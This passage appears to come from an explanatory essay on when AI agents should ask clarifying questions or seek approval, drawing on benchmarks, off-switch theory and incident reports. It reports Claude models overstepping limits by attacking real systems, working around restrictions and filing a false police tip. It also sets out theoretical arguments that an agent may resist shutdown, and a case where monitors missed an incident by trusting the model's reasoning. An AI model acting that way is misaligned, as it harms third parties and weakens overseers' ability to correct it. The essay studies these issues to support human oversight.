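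*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to such runs. The agents had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. In some tests, the search tool failed and returned unrelated paragraphs. The researchers asked the agent to assess each result in a copy of the conversation, so that being asked couldn't affect what it did next.

The agents judged a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgements in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

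The basic instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. But clearer instructions didn't solve the problem:

- Told that it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often gave up too soon. Where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
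- Told the limit, the three smallest general-purpose models mostly waited until their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen, these models roughly doubled their searches of a failing source without getting more answers right.
- Told to answer after five useless results in a row, no model followed the rule more than partly. Showing the smaller models a running count didn't make them stop on it either.

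Enforcing the rule from outside the agent worked. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the program removed every option except answering. Success rates rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over six conditions, including some where the source recovered or never failed. Telling the models the limit raised accuracy as much or more for several of them, but they used more searches.

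Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose own decisions about when to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a failing source from 40% to 51%, though the gain across all six conditions was too small to rule out chance.

The right number of failures to allow before stopping depends on the source. The researchers chose a limit of five for sources that recovered after at most three failures, and with this limit the agent sometimes gave up just before a slower source recovered. The benefit of stopping also depends on what the agent can do next. If it has no good answer in memory, it should ask someone or decline to answer instead of guessing.

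## Asking people to clarify a request

The shop's agent can look up how long a kettle's warranty lasts, but only the customer can tell it which kettle they own. A person is a less dependable source than a catalogue, because they may not know the answer, may not have decided what they want, or may misunderstand the question. Answering also takes the customer's time, which doesn't affect the agent's score unless the developer counts it.

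The value of asking a person depends partly on how the agent phrases the question. In the vacuum cleaner example, the agent was 78% likely to name the right filter, and learning which model the customer owned would have raised that to 98%. At the shop's stakes, that improvement is worth about 1 point, so the agent should ask even if it loses half a point for bothering the customer. But if half of all customers can't identify their model, asking gains only 0.49 points on average and is no longer worthwhile. Nearly everyone could say whether their cleaner is upright or has a hose, so that question would be worth asking.

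The timing of a question also matters. Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of interruptions. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey showed in 2004 that people's results depend on when in a task they are interrupted, and in 2008 Gloria Mark and colleagues measured what it takes to recover from a badly timed interruption.

### Gaps that appear once the work has begun

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether coding agents notice that they need to ask. The researchers, at the company Scale AI, took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve when the instructions were complete. Annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each task:

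- 42% were missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that didn't define quick.
- 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people list differently.
- 22% were contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that named southern ones.

The annotators rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing a common default or by searching the files. To check this, they kept only tasks that models almost never solved when they had no way to ask questions.

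Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compared each question with the list of blockers and returned the missing information if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Each question could resolve at most one blocker.

Four models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The lower figures understate how well the agents asked questions, because solving a task required resolving every blocker in it. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers would ask about all four only 13% of the time.

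Asking all the questions at the start would not have worked either. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved more than 60% of the blockers in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the request.

### Scoring the questions

To measure the questions themselves, Elfeki and colleagues defined

precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

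Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22.3% |
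| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the version of the paper that Elfeki and colleagues put on Scale's website. Another version gives GPT-5.3-Codex a precision of 25% on database tasks. That can't be right, because the model asked only one question per task and so could have resolved at most 6% of the blockers at that precision, but the same version reports 15%.

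The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and usually built on a wrong assumption without noticing that information was missing. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to target a blocker. Claude asked a similar number of questions on software and database tasks (4.7 and 4.5), but its precision was half as high on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in software tasks with plausible guesses because they know so many common software patterns, whereas a gap in an unfamiliar business database is easier to recognise.

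They also describe Claude as detecting uncertainty without acting on it. In 45% of the database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That figure comes from only 20 failures, in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, it did the same in 8 of 20.

Ask-F1 has two limits as a guide to how often an agent should ask. It weights precision and recall equally, no matter how much a question would burden the user or how much is at stake. And because every task has blockers, the benchmark never tests whether an agent refrains from asking questions when a request is clear.

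Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second with 77.3. The scores are unlabeled, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3, well above its original 24%, so the test or the scoring has probably changed. But the two leaders still score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 in the same ranking.

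### Changing how often an agent asks

How often a model asks also depends on the product it runs in. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., May 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding agents, first with default settings and then with an extra tool for asking and detailed instructions on when and how to use it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%. The most effective instructions told it that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded less to orders to ask than Codex did and kept relying on what it could infer from the existing code.

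GPT-5.5 could evidently ask useful questions, but the default settings kept it from asking enough. Requiring it to ask would probably do harm in ordinary use, where many requests have no blockers and the agent would have to invent questions.

Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions, with 120 tasks of one kind for training and 30 for testing. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found.

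This reward gives little weight to the user's attention. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. Developers with busier users could raise the penalty.

Training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, according to a summary in *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The model also solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks improved on software tasks too, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

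Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer supports this, as does the rise in precision, since a model that simply asked more would tend to waste more questions. But both kinds of task always contained blockers and used the same simulated colleague, so the model may have partly learned that tasks in this format call for questions. A test with some clear requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

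### When a question still helps

Gulati and colleagues found that for tasks with a missing goal, even a question about the right detail can come too late. The agent had no way to ask questions in their 84 tasks, so the results don't depend on whether it noticed that something was missing. A message from the user supplied the missing detail as an afterthought, such as that the result should be a spreadsheet file. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions.

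The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 90% | At 70% | At 50% | At 30% | At 10% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to use, short tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Which data to use, software repair | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| A rule to follow, software repair | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

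Each row is based on only 24 to 31 pairs of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance. Chance probably explains why agents in the second row did better with an early message than with complete instructions.

Clarification after the midpoint usually didn't leave agents worse off than never asking, although the paper's abstract states that it does. In the full results, agents that received the missing detail late scored below agents that never received it in only six of the 22 combinations of benchmark, missing detail and late timing (70% or 90%), and none of those six involved software repair. An agent that realises late that it misunderstood a request should therefore often still ask, particularly if it can revise its work easily.

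Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

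The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but all of these tasks had something missing. Some of the gaps were harmless, so its 52% asking rate could be too high, too low or about right. The researchers also conclude that the models asked about goals too late, but the evidence of a narrow early window for asking comes mainly from the short tool-use tasks. On the office tasks, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference.

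### Claude Code's questions

Benchmarks use requests with deliberate gaps, so they can't show how often agents ask for clarification in real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. It found that on more complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The Decoder's account of the study gives the first comparison, while a blog post by the software company Cosmic gives the second, with rates of 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

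Anthropic takes the first comparison to suggest that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. If harder tasks leave more unclear, a well-calibrated agent would ask more often on them, but so would many poorly calibrated ones. Suppose an agent needs to ask on 5 of 100 simple tasks and 20 of 100 complex ones, and actually asks on 5 simple tasks and 11 complex ones. Its rate more than doubles, but it asks on nine fewer complex tasks than it should. If it also chose those 11 tasks at random, only about two of them would require a question. Complex tasks also tend to take more steps, so an agent that stopped to ask at random after one step in fifty would ask more often on them too.

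Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, where Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the result. It also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so how often Claude asks partly reflects that training.

The reasons for stopping complicate the picture further. Claude classified them as follows:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
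|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
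| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about an eighth of the stops were to clarify a vague request. An agent may also stop to ask for a password when it has no doubt about what the user wants, or for approval when it is confident that its plan is right.

When a user interrupts Claude to supply missing context, Claude could perhaps have obtained it earlier by asking, so interruptions are some evidence of questions it should have asked. But people can interrupt only over mistakes they notice, so a low interruption rate may mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching closely. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let Claude act without approving each step.

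### People as a yardstick

Researchers have also compared the questions models ask with those people ask each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) studied "grounding acts", such as follow-up questions, which speakers use to establish that they understand one another. The researchers had a model write one side's turns in conversations between people. When the conversations were lessons between teachers and students, GPT-3.5 asked for clarification 85% less often than the people had.

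The models also asked for clarification in different places than people did. Their agreement with people on where to ask averaged 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. People agreed with each other significantly more about where grounding acts belonged, so the low figure isn't only due to the choice being arbitrary.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) instead compared how often assistants asked for clarification with how often people had to repair a misunderstanding. In logs of their conversations, the assistants' questions were significantly less frequent than the repairs. This comparison comes closer to measuring how often the assistants needed to ask, because each repair marks a point where understanding failed. It is still imperfect, since a question wouldn't have prevented every misunderstanding and people don't correct all of them.

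Claude Code asked its users for clarification more often than they interrupted it. But Anthropic's count of interruptions leaves out any corrections users made after the agent finished, so it may understate how often they corrected it.

A gap between models and people is a reason to look for missed questions, but the aim shouldn't be to close it. Two colleagues who have worked together for years ask each other little because they share so much background, so an agent meeting the same request for the first time should ask more than they would. An agent that has just read the whole project archive may need to ask less than a new employee. People may also perform poorly. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, a test of when AI tutors should help and when they should push a student to think harder, also scores human tutors, but calls them "a naturalistic reference, not a ceiling". Its human tutors pushed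 appropriately in only 18% of the moments that called for it, although the teachers who chose the moments picked ones where the tutoring could have been better.

### What human habits are good for

There is a good case for learning from how people ask questions, because an agent can't work out from its own uncertainty how much a question will bother the person answering it. Human conversation contains plenty of evidence about this. People save small questions, such as what colour a chart should be, for a convenient moment instead of ringing a manager at midnight. They know that asking a customer's age can cause offence, and that explaining why the pharmacist needs it usually helps. They offer two likely options when an open question would be hard to answer, and they avoid asking for something the other person has just said.

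An agent that ignored these habits could estimate its own uncertainty very well and still be exhausting to work with. In the value-of-information procedure that Dong and colleagues tested, someone has to set the penalty for each question, and human behaviour is a natural guide for setting it.

The agent need not ask at the same rate as people do. Suppose the shop's experienced employee consults the specialist whenever her confidence falls below 90%, which happens in 5% of cases. At the shop's stakes, that threshold implies that she values the specialist's time at half a point. A developer can give the agent the same threshold and have the agent compare its own confidence with it. The agent from the earlier example was below 90% in half of its cases, so it would ask in half of them.

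In practice, it is hard to infer from an employee's records how much of a burden she considered a question to be, because records seldom show how confident she was. Her threshold for asking may also reflect concerns the agent doesn't share, such as embarrassment at not knowing, in which case an agent that copied it exactly would ask too little. The burden can also change with the number of questions. A specialist who is happy to answer a question in one case out of twenty may resent one in every two, and the employee's records don't cover that situation, so the developer would have to ask the specialist.

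## Asking for permission when the agent is confident

A confidence threshold prevents a mistake only if the agent's confidence drops before it makes one. The shop's agent asks the specialist when it is less than 90% sure, so it won't ask about a false warranty period that it is 99% sure of. The same problem arises when the agent decides whether to ask a person for permission before acting.

### A robot with an off switch

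In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent has a reason to leave the final decision to a person. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person it serves. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

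Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.7, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is good, so waiting is never worse than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result, which holds for the same reason that free information never hurts in Good's theorem.

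| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.02 by waiting for a perfect judge and does slightly worse by waiting for one who errs 3% of the time. A robot that is 70% sure should wait unless the judge errs more than 46% of the time, but at 99% the limit is 2%. Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

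Now suppose the robot is 99% sure of actions that are good only 70% of the time. It estimates a value of 0.97 for acting and 0.96 for asking, so it acts, and gets 0.1 on average instead of the 0.66 it would have gotten by asking. The robot can't detect the error from its own calculation, but a developer can calculate the effect of requiring approval. Requiring approval loses about 0.01 per action when the robot's confidence is accurate and gains 0.56 when it is inflated in this way. Even if only one in fifty of its 99% estimates should have been 70%, requiring approval is slightly better on average, not counting the person's time.

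Making the robot permanently unsure is not a good alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra doubt reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience and mistaken beliefs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot with an accurate model of the person can do better than one that always obeys. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

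This advantage depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. When the model left out something that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a trial period, such as ten orders, in which the robot obeys while checking whether its model can explain each order. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying.

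Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the check can fail along with the rest of the program. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will seem to predict the person perfectly during the trial, and may then choose the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

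In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. The −50 therefore occurs in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which exceeds the person's gains from the other games.

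Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, and even a trivial reward may be enough to make it do so. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

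Even without programming errors, the conditions for deference are hard to meet. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent unsure of a person's goals will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. But people often stop an agent because they have seen something it hasn't.

### When the agent has learned all it can

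*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment, raises a further objection. An agent that defers because it is unsure has a reason to defer only until it learns what it wanted to know.

In the article's example, an agent considers three possible goals and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it infers that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40 out of 100 whichever is right. If the agent shuts down, the programmers, who know the right goal, will score 70, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the agent would do better still if it could avoid shutdown, watch people until it knew the right goal, and then score 90. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

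In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

When an agent stops deferring to people, the harm depends on what it has come to believe. If it has learned the right goal, people lose little, and Arbital accepts that a method that reliably taught agents the right goal would remove most of the problem. An agent that interprets evidence wrongly, as Carey's does, is dangerous because more evidence only makes it surer of the wrong goal. Uncertainty then gives it no reason to accept correction when people most need to correct it.

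Current assistants can stop asking too early in a similar way, even though they don't calculate the value of being switched off. Suppose the shop's agent reads a customer's order history, finds one vacuum cleaner, and no longer asks which model the customer owns. If the customer bought that one as a gift, the agent will confidently recommend the wrong filter.

### Information and authority

All these models treat the person's answer as information. An agent may also have to ask, no matter how much it knows, because the decision belongs to someone else.

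Suppose the agent has read a customer's messages and is certain that he will agree to pay £200 for a replacement. The value of information from asking him is zero, since his answer won't change what the agent expects to do. The agent still shouldn't charge his card until he agrees, because his agreement makes the charge legitimate. The agent can learn what he wants from any reliable source, but only he, or someone he has authorised, can give permission.

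Decision theory can represent this as a loss for acting without permission, which applies even if the result is good. At the shop, a loss of 3 points would make the half-point request worthwhile however confident the agent is. Someone other than the agent has to decide how large that loss is.

Imitation can also teach an agent not to ask for permission it needs. A manager who can approve refunds herself never asks for approval, so her records contain no such requests. An agent trained to imitate those records would issue refunds as if it had her authority. Giving it all her knowledge wouldn't fix this, because it would still lack that authority.

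Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* criticises the comparison between an AI model and a trusted professional on similar grounds. Professionals can lose a licence or face liability for a bad decision, which helps justify their discretion, but Claude faces no such checks. The article compares this with one argument against autonomous weapons, that a machine shouldn't decide to take a human life even if it is reliable enough. Few decisions are of that kind, and people can delegate ordinary ones. A shop owner could let the agent issue refunds below £50 without asking and decide on larger ones herself.

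### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because training is imperfect and a model may have harmful values or mistaken views. This means Claude should not actively undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop, but it does not have to obey them blindly.

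Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) says that people should keep control, particularly before high-stakes decisions. If an agent managing expenses finds that a company is spending too much on software subscriptions, the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. By default, Claude Code can read files in its working directory freely but must ask before it changes code or systems. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks.

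OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 instead tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask clarifying questions when appropriate, and to control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully limiting their real-world effects. This spares users many questions, but it relies on the model to recognize which of its assumptions are risky. Claude Code's default depends on the type of action, so it still works when the model is confident but wrong.

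### Agents that carried on

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models showed "biased reasoning", which tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

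Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more risk of real harm but still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence, but not the work leading up to it, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently judge the evidence better when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

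Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the exercise allowed the attack and almost never questioned this. It went ahead much less often in reruns that added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its mistake was about whether it had permission, so being more certain that the company was real would not have corrected it.

An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real. But it continued in most reruns, so Anthropic suggests the first result may have been luck.

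In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on their statements alone. In some cases, the stated belief may therefore have been an excuse rather than a confident error, and a confidence threshold would fail either way.

The models in these tests were told to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, taking severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

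Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases with minimal real-world impact. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data or to get past the limits of a tool. An agent that meets a restriction may have no doubt about the facts or the task, but it still needs permission, and the restriction is a sign that it doesn't have it.

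In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Requiring a person to approve anything the agent submits to an outside organisation could have prevented this without measuring the model's confidence. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

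### Which steps should need approval

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, which can't cover every situation. They think rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when judgement may not be robust, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. They also treat excessive caution as a real harm, so a rule that makes an agent ask before every step would have to do more good than harm.

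Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 changes a month to customer records, 50 of which are irreversible. Once a month, it is about to delete the wrong record and is certain it has the right one. The deletion would lose 1,000 points, and each request for approval loses half a point.

| Approval needed for | Cost of requests | Share of bad deletions the reviewer catches | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
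| Steps where the agent is unsure | Depends on its doubts | 0% | None from this error |
| Irreversible changes | 25 | 90% | 875 |
| Every change, with a careful reviewer | 500 | 90% | 400 |
| Every change, with a tired reviewer | 500 | 40% | −100 |

The catch rates are invented, but a person who approves hundreds of harmless changes is likely to read the next one less carefully. Requiring approval only for irreversible changes saves the reviewer's attention for the requests that matter most. The agent can still use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask about the other 950 changes.

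The reviewer needs to see both what the agent is about to do and why. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A human reviewer who saw only the agent's explanation could make the same mistake. For the deletion, the request should show the record and the customer's instruction so the reviewer can check whether they match.

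## Training agents to seek according to their own uncertainty

For the 950 changes a month that need no approval, the shop's agent still has to decide when to ask. Developers can train this decision with reinforcement learning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses some points, declining earns nothing, and each act of seeking also loses some points. Training favours whichever option earns the most on average, so the two penalties determine what the agent learns. The table gives the best policy in four settings, assuming the specialist is always right.

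| Loss if wrong | Charge for asking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ask every time |
| 0 | 0.5 | Ask below 50% confidence, otherwise guess |
| 4 | 0.5 | Ask below 90% confidence, otherwise answer |
| 4 | 1.5 | Never ask; decline below 80% confidence |

The third row uses the shop's real stakes. The second keeps the same charge for the specialist's time but ignores the harm from wrong answers. Without that harm in the reward, the charge is far too high, so the agent guesses in the 30% of cases where it is 80% sure.

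With no loss for errors, the agent also never declines. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong marking, some guess always scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers this way and give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, which makes answering worthwhile only above t. A target of 80% gives the shop's penalty of 4. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

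### When calls are free

If calling a tool carries no penalty and its output never misleads the agent, calling it every time is an optimal policy. Agents can therefore learn to over-seek from reward as well as from imitation.

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in Search-R1, a method that trains models to search and rewards only right answers. With one training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.3 searches per question on a set of factual questions, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7. The larger model searched about twice as often, even though one would expect it to know more.

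In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly with zero, one or two searches early in training. Late in training, the model searched substantially more on all three groups of questions, and poor search results had turned some of its right answers into wrong ones.

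Some rewards pay for calls outright. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one that subtracts 0.1 if the model's first turn contains no tool call. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out a less obvious case, in which the model earns credit for each call that matches a reference solution. Extra calls raise the chance of a match, so the method subtracts

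α × (calls beyond the budget) / budget

where the budget depends on the number of calls in the reference solution and α sets how strict the penalty is.

But a reference solution also serves as a demonstration. *ARCHER* (2026) gives a model full credit for not using the calculator when the reference did not use it, and deducts 0.2 if the model does. When the reference did use the calculator, the model must call it to earn the credit. Gao's worry about a clone that copies its demonstrator's calculator use applies here too, even though the training is reinforcement learning.

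When training doesn't penalize tool calls, whether a model learns to make more or fewer of them depends on the tool. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use image tools cut its calls from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12, apparently without any explicit penalty. An unpenalized call doesn't change the reward when the model would be right either way, and it lowers the reward on average when the tool sometimes misleads the model.

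### Charging for calls

Wang and colleagues' method, OTC, multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. In one version, the program records n, the fewest calls that have so far produced a right answer to each question. If n is at least 1, a right answer with m calls earns

sin(πm / (m + n))

This multiplier is 1 when m equals n, 0.87 when m is twice n, and 0.71 when m is three times n. If the model has ever answered the question without searching, a right answer earns 1 with no search and 0.87 with one. A wrong answer earns nothing. Wang and colleagues multiply the two rewards because, when they added them, models learned to collect the bonus for few calls without answering correctly.

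The results depended on the model and the questions. The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues' tests of the same method.

| Model and questions | Searches, no charge | Searches, OTC | Right answers, no charge | Right answers, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, multi-step | 3.74 | 1.46 | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, factual | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, single-step | 1.41 | 1.02 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
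| 4 billion parameters, multi-step | 3.16 | 2.06 | 45.4% | 41.3% |

The penalty removed mostly needless searches in the first and third rows, but it also removed needed ones in the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that such penalties teach models to suppress calls indiscriminately.

That is surprising, because a deduction of 0.13 is small. A model with a 50% chance of being right alone and 90% after one search should still search, since its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.87, or 0.78. The training algorithm may explain the result. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each question several times and divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group. If half the attempts are right and half wrong, the two halves get scores of +1 and −1. If all are right but half used a needless search, the scores are again +1 and −1. Saving one search on a question the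 model always gets right therefore counts as much as being right on a question it gets right half the time.

A fixed value of n also doesn't account for lucky guesses. One correct guess sets n to zero, and the model then earns less for every search on that question, even if it would usually guess wrong.

*AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts for the difficulty of each problem. On competition mathematics, it reports a 6.6-point rise in accuracy with 44% fewer tool calls, compared with a 14.2% fall in accuracy for OTC. The OTC figure matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' results. The test has only thirty problems, so OTC's fall is equivalent to one problem and AdaTIR's rise to two.

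### Rewarding confident searches

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not penalize searching. The model earns a point for a right answer only if it was confident in every search it made, meaning that every token in its search queries had a probability of at least 0.4. If it answers without searching, the answer only needs to be right.

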